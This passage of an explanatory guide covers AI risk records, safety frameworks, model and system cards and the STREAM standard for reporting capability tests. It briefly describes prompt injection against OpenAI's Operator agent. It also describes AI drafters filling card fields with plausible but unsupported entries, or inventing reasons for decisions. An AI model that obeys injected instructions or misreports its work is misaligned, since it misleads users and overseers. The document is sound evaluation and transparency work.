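The model succeeded in 1 of 40 runs, or 2.5%. Tarnwell assumes that real networks are ten times harder, which lowers the success rate to 0.25%. At that rate, 200 attempts a year would produce 0.5 successful attacks, which is the rating before safeguards. The safeguards missed 6 of 120 requests, or 5%, so the rating after safeguards is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 attacks a year, or one in 40 years. Tarnwell set its limit of one attack in 20 years in November 2026, before it had any results.

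This calculation is less precise than it looks, because two of the inputs are guesses. With 400 attempts a year instead of 200, the rating would be exactly at the limit. The calculation also treats all attackers as equally able, although those who can get past the filters are probably better at the rest of the attack too.

The tester's objection is the most serious problem. One success in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13% (the top of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the rating after safeguards would be about 0.13, well over the limit. I think the chief executive made a poor decision, but readers can at least see why from the entry.

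In May, outside developers start using better agent software with the model, which is one of the triggers for review. Tarnwell's testers repeat the simulated break-in with that software on 18 May, and the model, whose weights haven't changed since February, succeeds in 6 of 40 runs, or 15%. The rating before safeguards rises to 200 × 0.015 = 3 attacks a year, and the rating after safeguards rises to 0.15, three times the limit.

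The rating will fall back under the limit only if the safeguards miss at most 1 request in 60. Tarnwell restricts automated security work to customers whose identity it has checked, and in a new test 2 of 200 disguised requests get through, which gives a rating of 0.03. But the true miss rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would put the rating at about 0.11. This time the owner accepts the risk only until the end of June and orders a larger test. The February figures stay in the entry.

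The last field of the entry tells Tarnwell which outside documents it now has to check.

| Document | Statement at release | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card, which doubles as the transparency report | The model broke into the simulated network in 1 of 40 runs | A dated addition with the new result, the agent software and the new restriction |
| Model Report for the EU's AI Office | The remaining cyber risk is acceptable | An updated report with a new argument |
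| Customer guide | Any customer may use the model for security testing | Only verified customers may, with instructions for applying |
| Safety framework | Testers use Tarnwell's own agent software | A new version with reasons, if Tarnwell changes its test method for good |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, Tarnwell must update its Model Report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. US state law addresses this less directly. Tarnwell made the statement in its system card honestly in February, but the company will struggle to claim good faith if it repeats the statement in June without the new result.

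The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found even leading firms with safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

### How safety frameworks tie the record to decisions

Recording a risk in the register doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A safety framework is supposed to create that obligation through conditional promises, and it should also name who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

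The evaluator METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. The policies differ more on the other elements.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 | Examples of the differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security for model weights | 11 | NVIDIA limits access to essential staff at first; Amazon describes isolated networks, encryption and hardware keys |
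| Capability thresholds | 9 | Most companies describe a capability in words; xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Amazon won't deploy until it has adequate safeguards; Google DeepMind gives examples of when risk is acceptable |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Naver aims for every three months; Microsoft commits to at least every six |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | G42 must pause if it can't reach the required security level; NVIDIA mentions mechanisms to pause "when necessary" |
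| Full elicitation | 7 | Anthropic tests versions without safety training; Google DeepMind "seek[s]" to add suitable tools |

These counts show whether an element is present, not how strong it is. G42 and NVIDIA both count as having conditions for halting development, but only G42's wording is clear enough for an outsider to know when the company would have to stop. The comparison dates from December 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since adopted a new policy.

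The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They usually describe what a model can do, not how much harm to expect. For example, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Tarnwell could likewise set a threshold at success in 10% of simulated break-ins, which its model would have crossed in May. The company would no longer need to guess the number of attacks a year, but it would have to justify the 10% figure. Bengio and colleagues note that companies often don't make this connection between capabilities and real-world harm explicit.

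xAI's numerical limits are easier to check. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That measures how well the safeguards work on those questions, though, and says little about what an attacker could get from the model after removing them.

Management usually makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides and can accept the remaining risk. Microsoft gives the decision to the executives in charge of AI governance, and Cohere gives it to its chief scientist. Naver, unusually, leaves it to the board or the board's risk committee.

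Senior managers also have to think about revenue and competitors, so it helps to record the safety team's recommendation separately from the final decision. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports its advisory group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. At Microsoft, executives receive test results from before and after mitigation and must judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

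### Why records come late or not at all

Studies of practitioners suggest that most teams keep much weaker records than these policies assume. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 people on four teams at one large technology company. The researchers interviewed each person before and after asking them to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with.

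The teams kept information about their data in wikis, slides, newsletters, emails and code. Several participants considered the code the best documentation, partly because separate documents go out of date. Code shows what a team did to its data, but rarely why. One team started recording where its data came from only after it built a model on a dataset of unknown origin. A team member described the otherwise useful data as "useless just because there was no documentation on it".

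Participants mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and gave less thought to whether they should use it. They didn't connect the datasheet questions with the harms they were meant to reveal. When they couldn't answer a question, they typically didn't ask anyone for help.

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, found similar problems across more companies. They interviewed 24 practitioners, 12 from AI platform companies, eight from big technology corporations and four from consulting firms. The main obstacle was motivation, because documentation took time, didn't count towards promotion and did little for the person writing it. One participant, who led documentation work at a large organisation, said that practitioners see no reason to spend time writing down what they already know. A startup executive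 said that the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager.

The knowledge is then lost when the people who have it leave. One participant said a model's documentation was very hard to update because the model had changed many times within a few months and its owner had then left the company. Engineers also tend to do the writing because they know the details, even when the readers aren't technical. Many of the engineers had no training in this kind of writing. Chang and Custis suggest sharing the work, with product managers setting the structure and technical writers adapting it for other audiences.

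Some teams had found remedies, such as making documentation a condition of the launch review or giving it its own task in the project plan. Others took rough notes as they worked and tidied them up at the end of each stage. The rough notes seem especially suitable for a risk record, because they preserve what people thought before they knew how things would turn out.

Winecoff and Bogen report that people under time pressure copy text from another system's documentation or leave questions blank. They also found that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. The new laws may therefore improve documentation, though a team that writes only for compliance can miss risks that the rules don't mention.

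Both interview studies are small and predate the current laws. Chang and Custis also recruited only people who already worked on documentation, so practice elsewhere may well have been worse. Frontier developers have larger safety teams and more to lose, but they also release models quickly, and their staff change jobs often. There is also little direct evidence that better records lead to better decisions. Winecoff and Bogen found plausible arguments for this but few studies that tested it.

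### Writing by hand, capturing with tools or drafting with AI

Practitioners in these studies often asked for automation. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested a tool that automates only part of the documentation process. They had first checked 132 public model documents and found that fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. The model-sharing site Hugging Face encourages documentation by labeling its documentation pages "model cards" and offering training, but its pages contained about as much information as ordinary GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards.

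Their tool, DocML, works inside the notebook software where data scientists write code and notes. It displays the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns the user about empty sections before export. The researchers call this nudging. The tool also links each section to the code it describes, which they call traceability.

Sixteen people took part in an experiment, half with the tool and half without. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted it in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the documentation.

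Three of the eight participants who used DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race as an input, while nobody in the group without it did. Seven of the eight DocML users used its links to find the relevant code. Most participants without the tool corrected the model card but left the old text in the notebook, so the two did not match.

DocML didn't help people find the planted contradictions. The group using it fixed 9 of 24, and the group without it fixed 10. The experiment was also too small and short to show whether nudging works in daily use, particularly since both groups had just read about model cards.

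This suggests dividing the work of keeping a risk record by type of information. Software should capture whatever it can record exactly, including model versions, data sources, test settings, raw outputs, dates and approvals. This is more reliable than memory and takes little effort once the system is running. People should write down how harm could occur, the assumptions, the reasons for a decision and the objections to it. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the parts people write are often the most important for managing risk and also the most likely to go out of date. Giving each entry a review date and a named owner should help keep it current.

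AI models can now draft most of the internal risk record, so lack of time is no longer a good excuse for not keeping one. But a model asked to explain a decision will produce a plausible reason whether or not it was the real one. A busy manager may then approve a false reason, which becomes part of the official record. It is safer for the decision-maker to write or dictate a few rough sentences and have the AI tidy them up, with the original kept on file.

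AI may be more useful for checking the record than for drafting it. Participants in the DocML experiment together fixed only 19 of 48 contradictions, and a frontier developer has far more text to compare. An AI system could compare every new test result with the register and the published documents, and alert the owner to any conflict. The developer should probably not give this job to the model under assessment, and no AI system that drafts or checks the record should be able to alter the raw logs.

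## Writing a model card or system card

A developer that keeps good internal records can write most of a model card by selecting from them. The usual template is still the nine-field one that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. They had fairly simple models in mind, such as one that detects smiles in photographs, and expected developers to adapt the template. Frontier developers now write system cards that can run to hundreds of pages, but the nine fields cover most of what a reader needs first.

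### The nine fields

Suppose Tarnwell is writing a card for its planned tool for screening job applications. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Useless entry | Useful entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Advanced AI screening model | Version 2.1, January 2028. Replaces 2.0, which treated part-time work as unemployment |
| Intended use | For HR teams | Sorts English-language applications for office jobs, for a recruiter to read. Not for automatic rejection |
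| Factors | Performance may vary | Age, sex, disability and career breaks could affect scores. No results for disability, because too few applicants disclosed one |
| Metrics | Highly accurate | Share of qualified applicants who score below the cut-off of 0.6, because recruiters rarely notice these errors |
| Evaluation data | Internal test set | 4,000 applications to 12 Irish employers in 2027. Two recruiters rated each one |
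| Training data | Diverse datasets | 310,000 applications from 2019 to 2026; 71% for technology jobs, 38% from women |
| Quantitative analyses | 93% accuracy | Misses 7% of qualified applicants overall, but 15% of women over 50 (95% confidence interval 11–20%) |
| Ethical considerations | Tarnwell takes fairness seriously | The tool affects people's livelihoods. It doesn't see names or photos, but graduation dates still reveal age |
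| Caveats and recommendations | Use responsibly | No tests on applicants over 65. Employers should read a random sample of low-scoring applications every month |

**Model details** cover who made the model and when, its type and version, its licence, and where to send questions. The version matters because models with the same name can behave very differently. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for two versions of a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers reduced the problem in later versions.

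**Intended use** covers the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses it advises against. The second part is often more informative, especially if buyers could mistake the model for something similar. In another sample card, for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues suggested uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photos. They ruled out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photos had judged only how faces looked. A reader who knows this reason can also rule out uses the card doesn't mention, such as measuring customer satisfaction.

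**Factors** are whatever might change how well the model works, including groups of people, equipment and surroundings. The developer should list the factors it thinks matter and the ones it tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, the factors thought to matter included skin type, race, camera hardware, lighting and humidity. The evaluation covered only age and gender, because no public set of smiling photos had labels for the rest.

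In the **Metrics** section, the developer lists its measures of performance and explains why it chose them. A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer picks a cut-off above which the score counts as a "yes". A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The cut-off people prefer depends on their position. For example, the operator of a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance worry about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritised.

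**Evaluation data** should resemble the situations in which people will use the model and also include harder cases. For example, if the people in a workplace are mostly similar, a second test set could add children, older people and others the model might struggle with. Public datasets are preferable because outsiders can repeat the test. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that they chose the smile detector's data "as a basic proof-of-concept", so readers know not to rely on the results for a real product.

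**Training data** should ideally get as much detail as evaluation data. If the data is confidential, the developer can still describe how it is distributed across groups. The entry in OpenAI's December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card* is weak. It lists three sources of training data: public information on the internet, information from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* uses almost the same sentence for a 2024 model that detects harmful content, so the sentence doesn't help readers tell the two models apart. The moderation document does also outline how OpenAI curated the data.

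**Quantitative analyses** are the results, split by the chosen factors, with confidence intervals where possible. The smile detector missed more smiles on men than on women, and the smiles it reported on older men were wrong much more often than those it reported for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. Capability tests on frontier models need more explanation, which the next section covers.

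**Ethical considerations** include sensitive data, possible harms, who would suffer them, and what the developer did to reduce them. If the developer can't estimate how likely a harm is, it should say so and note that it considered the harm. Developers can easily fill this field with statements of good intentions. Even the sample card for the smile detector has a thin entry, noting only that the photos show celebrities and that the researchers inferred no new information about them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) proposes rewriting the field in terms of trustworthiness and risk management. It also raises the concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators more than the people a model affects. If a developer keeps a risk register, that is better material for this field than a statement of values.

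**Caveats and recommendations** cover what the developer hasn't tested and what users should do about it. A caveat is more useful if it comes with an action. For a model that screens job applications, "read twenty rejected applications a month" is easier for an employer to act on than "results may contain errors".

### Why results are split by group and condition

Averages hide failures that affect small groups. Mitchell and colleagues give two older examples. Car makers introduced female crash-test dummies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women.

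Splitting results by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. In a 1976 case against General Motors, Black women argued that the company discriminated against them in hiring. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. The same thing can happen with error rates, as in this invented example with four groups of equal size:

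| Error rate | Under 50 | Over 50 | Both ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Men | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both sexes | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model fails nine times as often for older women and younger men as for everyone else, but a card would show this only if it broke down the results by sex and age together. Comparing women with men, or younger people with older people, would show no difference.

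A model card should also report results separately for each test condition, for the same reason. Face detectors are often less accurate in dim light, so a good average score from a brightly lit test is little use to someone installing cameras in a dim car park.

However, smaller groups give less certain results. If a model makes 2 errors on 20 people, the measured error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group, but labels for race and gender are sensitive and often someone else's guess. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using people's descriptions of themselves, or else stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them.

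### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, free to organisations it has vetted. Platforms can find known abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of confirmed material. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms need a classifier to estimate whether an image shows abuse.

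OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the tool. ROOST, which develops free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, describes it in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) as the first for any CSAM classifier. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) assess the card in more detail in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Three of the five contributors, Margaret Mitchell, J. Nathan Matias and ROOST's president Camille François, had called for such cards earlier in the year, so a favourable verdict was likely.

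The card doesn't follow the 2018 template exactly, but its contents fit the nine fields fairly well.

| Field | What OpenAI's card covers |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | Architecture, training method and publication date |
| Intended use | Intended uses, and how to build the classifier into a wider child-safety system |
| Factors | Age, race and sex; photographs and AI-generated images |
| Metrics | The trade-off between finding more abuse and raising fewer false alarms |
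| Evaluation data | Images held back from training, OpenAI's own traffic and trials by partners |
| Training data | Case material from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), with sections on composition and the removal of duplicates |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by demographic group |
| Ethical considerations | No section of that name, but one on handling the data |
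| Caveats and recommendations | Weaker results for the youngest children and some demographic groups; no tests on video |

The most important result is a difference by race. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the miss rate for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

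An overall figure could easily have hidden this. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that one in ten abuse images in the test set was tagged as Black and that the classifier found 88% of the rest. It would then have found about 85% overall, which looks respectable.

The tags record estimated race, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Still, if the test set is representative, Black children are less protected. Outsiders don't know whether other companies' classifiers do better, because those companies don't publish cards. A safety team that knows about the gap can send more of the affected images to human reviewers while OpenAI works on the cause.

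#### How many flags are right

The detection rate doesn't tell a platform how often the classifier's flags will be right. That also depends on how common illegal images are among its uploads. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of legal ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier. Out of a million images:

| | 1 in 10,000 is illegal | 1 in 100 is illegal |
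| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal images | 100 | 10,000 |
| Illegal images flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Legal images flagged | About 1,000 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 8% | About 90% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the first platform, reviewers would see about 11 legal images for every illegal one, and closing accounts automatically would mostly punish innocent people. On the second, about one flag in ten would be wrong, which is still too many for automatic reports to the police.

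Test sets usually contain a much higher share of illegal images than ordinary uploads do, because a test needs enough of them to measure performance. A developer that publishes only the share of flags that were correct on its test set will therefore make the tool look far better than it will be on most platforms, so a card has to describe the test data and the intended use. In its card, OpenAI explains why results on held-back test images can differ greatly from results on real traffic. The company also gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

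OpenAI also ran the classifier on images its users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with finding the same number among 52% as many flags (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

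This comparison is useful to OpenAI, but another company can't use it to work out how many reviewers to hire. About 19% of the new tool's flags would be right if 10% of the old tool's were, and about 77% would be right if 40% of the old tool's were.

Three early partners reported results of their own, also according to Newsroom America:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material.
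- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

Ranking these numbers would be a mistake. The first two are shares of flags, but fal counted only high-confidence flags, and a ban isn't the same as a confirmed image. SafetyKit measured a detection rate, which doesn't measure false alarms. Differences in what people upload could also matter a lot. With the invented error rates above, 72% of flags would be right on a platform where about 1 image in 350 is illegal, but 25% would be right where about 1 in 2,700 is.

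#### What buyers lacked before

Until this card came out, buyers often couldn't even find out what kind of classifier they were getting. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) describes two approaches. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on illegal material but can miss abuse if the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Without knowing which approach a tool uses, safety teams set the wrong cut-offs, assign reviewers badly, or give up on the tool.

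Developers withheld their results partly because they worried that offenders would exploit known weaknesses, and because nobody wanted to be the first to publish imperfect numbers with no competitor's results beside them. They also faced little competitive pressure to publish, as there were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation such as NCMEC could keep a secure test set and run every developer's classifier on it. That would produce comparable results without anyone else having to hold illegal images.

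ROOST is also applying some pressure through Coop, its free tool for reviewing flagged content. Coop displays a model card for every outside classifier that users connect to it, and users see empty fields if the developer hasn't supplied the information.

### What a system card adds

The classifier does a single job, and its users decide what happens after it flags an image. A chatbot or an agent is harder to describe in nine fields because its risks depend on the tools it can use and the safeguards around it.

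OpenAI's *Operator System Card* is an early example. Operator was an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, built on the model GPT-4o. Hidden instructions in a web page could mislead it, an attack known as prompt injection. Operator could also make a mistake that was hard to undo, or carry out a harmful request. OpenAI's safeguards included training it to refuse high-risk tasks, asking the user to confirm critical actions, and monitoring for threats. There would have been no reason to mention confirmation prompts in a card for GPT-4o alone, although they may be the most important protection for a user.

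Sidhpurwala and colleagues divide the contents of system cards into four categories: the system's overview and intended use, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. All four have counterparts in the original model card, so a model card can serve as one section of a system card. The longest cards also give a detailed account of attempts to make the product do harm, a subject Mitchell and colleagues barely discussed.

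The large developers have adapted the idea in different ways. The middle columns below follow a 2025 comparison by Sidhpurwala and colleagues, and the last column adds figures from 2026 where available.

| Developer | Main documents | Emphasis | Recent example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | System cards | Tests required by its safety policy, prompt injection, risks when the model operates a computer, deliberate attacks by testers | More than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
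| OpenAI | System cards for models and features | Abilities and limits, safety tests before and after release, tests by outside evaluators | About 28,000 words for GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Model cards, with separate safety documents and guides for developers | Information about the model in one place, policies and system-level safety in others | |
| Meta | System cards for Facebook and Instagram, and later for generative AI features | Which signals a ranking system uses and what users can control | |

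The word count for GPT-6 Astra comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' model cards into trading cards. The site covers 28 models from nine developers, including three recent Meta models.

These differences make it hard to compare products. A company choosing between two agents might want to know how often prompt injection succeeds against each. One developer may cover this in its system card and another in a separate guide, and the two may have tested with different attacks. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a common structure that software can read. They also propose giving each known safety flaw an identification number, as the software industry already does for security flaws, so that a customer could look up whether the developer has fixed it.

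### Short updates and long cards

Developers release models so often that they don't write every card from scratch. In the December 2025 update mentioned earlier, which introduced GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote that its approach to safety measures was "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. To learn how the safeguards work, readers therefore have to consult those two cards as well, and they can't tell from "largely" what changed.

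This matters more when the product has gained new abilities. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new mode in which the image generator can reason, search the web and produce several images from one prompt. OpenAI built the safeguards on the same foundations as those for version 1.5. That is sensible, but old test results don't show whether the safeguards also work on images that draw on live search results.

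A good update should list what changed, which tests the developer repeated, and which results it carried over from an earlier version. Tarnwell might write, for example: "The filters are the same as in March. With web search on, 9 of 200 disguised requests got through, compared with 4 of 200 in March. Other results are from March." These numbers are invented. A note this short would save readers from comparing two long documents.

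Full cards have the opposite problem of being too long. Reading 28,000 words takes almost two hours at 240 words a minute, and Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026 and six OpenAI models between December 2025 and September 2026. Most customers won't read that much and will rely on the developer's summary, a journalist or an AI model to find out what is important. A developer can therefore disclose a serious weakness on page 140 and be fairly sure that most customers won't see it.

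Evaluators need the detail in the long version, so it is better to keep it and put a card of one or two pages at the front, with the nine fields and links to the evidence. The card should include the worst results as well as the average ones. Dividing the rest by task also helps. OpenAI published its classifier card as about twenty short web pages, so an engineer can go straight to the page on limitations.

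A summary can be too short to be useful. Free Systems gives GPT-6 Astra a capability score of 99, which is easy to remember but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to use the model for a particular job. It is more useful to read on the same trading card that the model leaves substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes.

### How developers fill in cards and whether people use them

Most model cards come from outside the frontier developers. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them from individuals and small teams. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of these models' documentation, analysed about 32,000 model cards from the site. Their quality varied a great deal, and they often had missing or incomplete sections on evaluation and limitations, which readers most need to judge a model's risks.

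The study covers enough cards to give a good picture of what people write when nobody makes them fill in every field. It can't show whether the entries are true, and it offers little evidence about the much longer cards of frontier developers. Bhat and colleagues found a similar weakness in a smaller study of 132 documents, which contained few explanations of how developers had dealt with ethical problems.

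Liang and colleagues also added cards to models and found a moderate increase in downloads. This is some of the only evidence that cards change what people do, and it gives developers a selfish reason to write them. But people may download a model because a full page makes it look well maintained, without reading the limitations. To find out whether cards lead to better choices, researchers would have to check whether readers avoid models that are unsuitable for their task.

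Cards can also be more useful if they let readers explore the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggested a slider to show how error rates change with the cut-off. Crisan and colleagues tested interactive cards in 2022 and found that they helped people understand a model's behaviour better than standard cards did, according to a short summary in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Better understanding can help people use a model well, but they may still ignore a limitation they understand.

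Interactive cards seem particularly promising for classifiers. A platform could enter its number of uploads and its estimate of how many are illegal, and the card would calculate how many flags to expect and how many would be wrong. The safety team could then choose a cut-off that produces no more flags than its reviewers can handle. The developer would not need to release any images.

### Cards drafted by AI

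Small teams often don't have time to write good cards, so researchers have tried to automate the work. MetaGAI is a benchmark for generating both model cards and the equivalent cards for datasets. To build it, Zhang and colleagues began with 15,727 candidates and kept 2,541 for which they could match a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Typically, the paper explains the design, the code contains the settings, and the Hugging Face page gives the licence.

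The researchers used AI to write a reference card from all three sources. One model found relevant passages, three small models each wrote a draft, and larger models checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. The models under test then wrote a card from the paper alone. They measured completeness as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the new card also filled. For a sample of 500 cards, three AI judges also rated the quality of the entries.

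The main finding was a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Anyone who judges cards by counting filled fields can therefore reward a model for writing something plausible where the paper contains no answer. The completeness measure has the same weakness because it counts wrong and correct entries equally.

The reference cards are decent but not a gold standard. Two experts rated a sample of 100 from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues highlight an average of 4.41, but that came from only one expert. The other's average was about 3.7, which brings the combined average to about 4.07. Both experts thought editing helped, rating the edited cards 0.7 to 0.8 points above an unedited draft. So the benchmark can show whether a model writes roughly the same card as a careful AI system with more sources, but it can't fully show whether the card is right.

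The tests also used small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect writer can't find information that isn't in the source. In MetaGAI, the three drafting models produced very similar text for ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little on that topic.

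A developer that uses AI to draft its own card is in a much better position, since it can give the AI its test logs, risk register and record of decisions. It should tell the AI to link every entry to evidence and to leave a field blank if there is none. Someone on the team can then find the missing answer, or publish the card with a note that nobody has tested that item yet.

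## Reporting test results so that others can judge them

Tarnwell's system card reports that its model broke into a simulated network in 1 of 40 runs. This is true, but a reader can't tell from it how dangerous the model is. The simulated network may be much easier to attack than a real hospital's. The testers may have used the public version of the model, which refuses most such requests, or a version without refusals. The reader also doesn't know what tools the model had, how often a human professional would have succeeded, or how many successes would have stopped the release.

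STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is the most detailed list of what such a reader needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most of it would also suit tests in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

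### What STREAM requires and why

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and one point for a more complete account. Some criteria are alternatives (human or automatic grading, for instance), so at most 23 normally apply to one test.

| Group | What the report must state | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that it has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer | Readers mistake a textbook quiz for a test of laboratory skill |
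| Construction and scoring (9) | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | Errors in the key or a lenient grader shift the score |
| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | A low score may only reflect refusals or a weak effort by the testers |
| Performance (3) | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | The developer can pick the most convenient run |
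| Baseline (5) | How human experts did and under what conditions, or another point of comparison | A score of 60% looks low even if experts get 40% |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term progress, time for review, disagreements | The developer can reconcile any result with its decision |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with an invented example. In one, the threat is a small group of novices with about $15,000 who want to make a known dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for them, so the developer tests how well the model can troubleshoot virology experiments. The developer decides beforehand that a score below the 60% that science undergraduates get would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has it, because multiple-choice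 questions are easier than laboratory work. Many tests give stronger evidence in one direction than the other, and readers need to know which direction that is.

Elicitation can change the conclusion drawn from a test. In another of the invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers. Human experts average 62%, so the developer could truthfully describe the same model as below or above expert level.

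Safeguards also make test results harder to judge. Attackers may get around them, so testers need results from both the released version and one with few safeguards, as Anthropic had with Mythos and Fable. But removing safeguards through extra training can make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests than the one without.

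Human baselines need as much care as model scores. Experts who are short of time or have no reason to try hard will score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Some developers compare a new model only with their previous ones, so each model may look just slightly more capable than the last, even as its absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

Another criterion is that the developer report what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In STREAM's example, the developer gives government institutes in Britain and the US a list of five conditions before testing, and meeting any three would raise the model's risk level. The developer may still change its mind later, but it has to do so openly.

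STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for an honest description of a useless test. It also doesn't fully cover uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. These studies matter more as benchmarks become too easy for models, and a report should mention their limits. For safety, participants may have to make a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen. They may also have only days to learn skills that an attacker could practise for months.

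### What three published reports contained

Three of STREAM's creators soon used it to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. The researchers sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

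Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. The documentation of individual tests met fewer. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Claude report reached 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report reached 5 of 19. So each company could have improved its reporting a good deal by copying what the others already did.

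Two of the gaps could have changed a reader's view of the risk. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden o3's improvement. OpenAI wasn't careless, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report.

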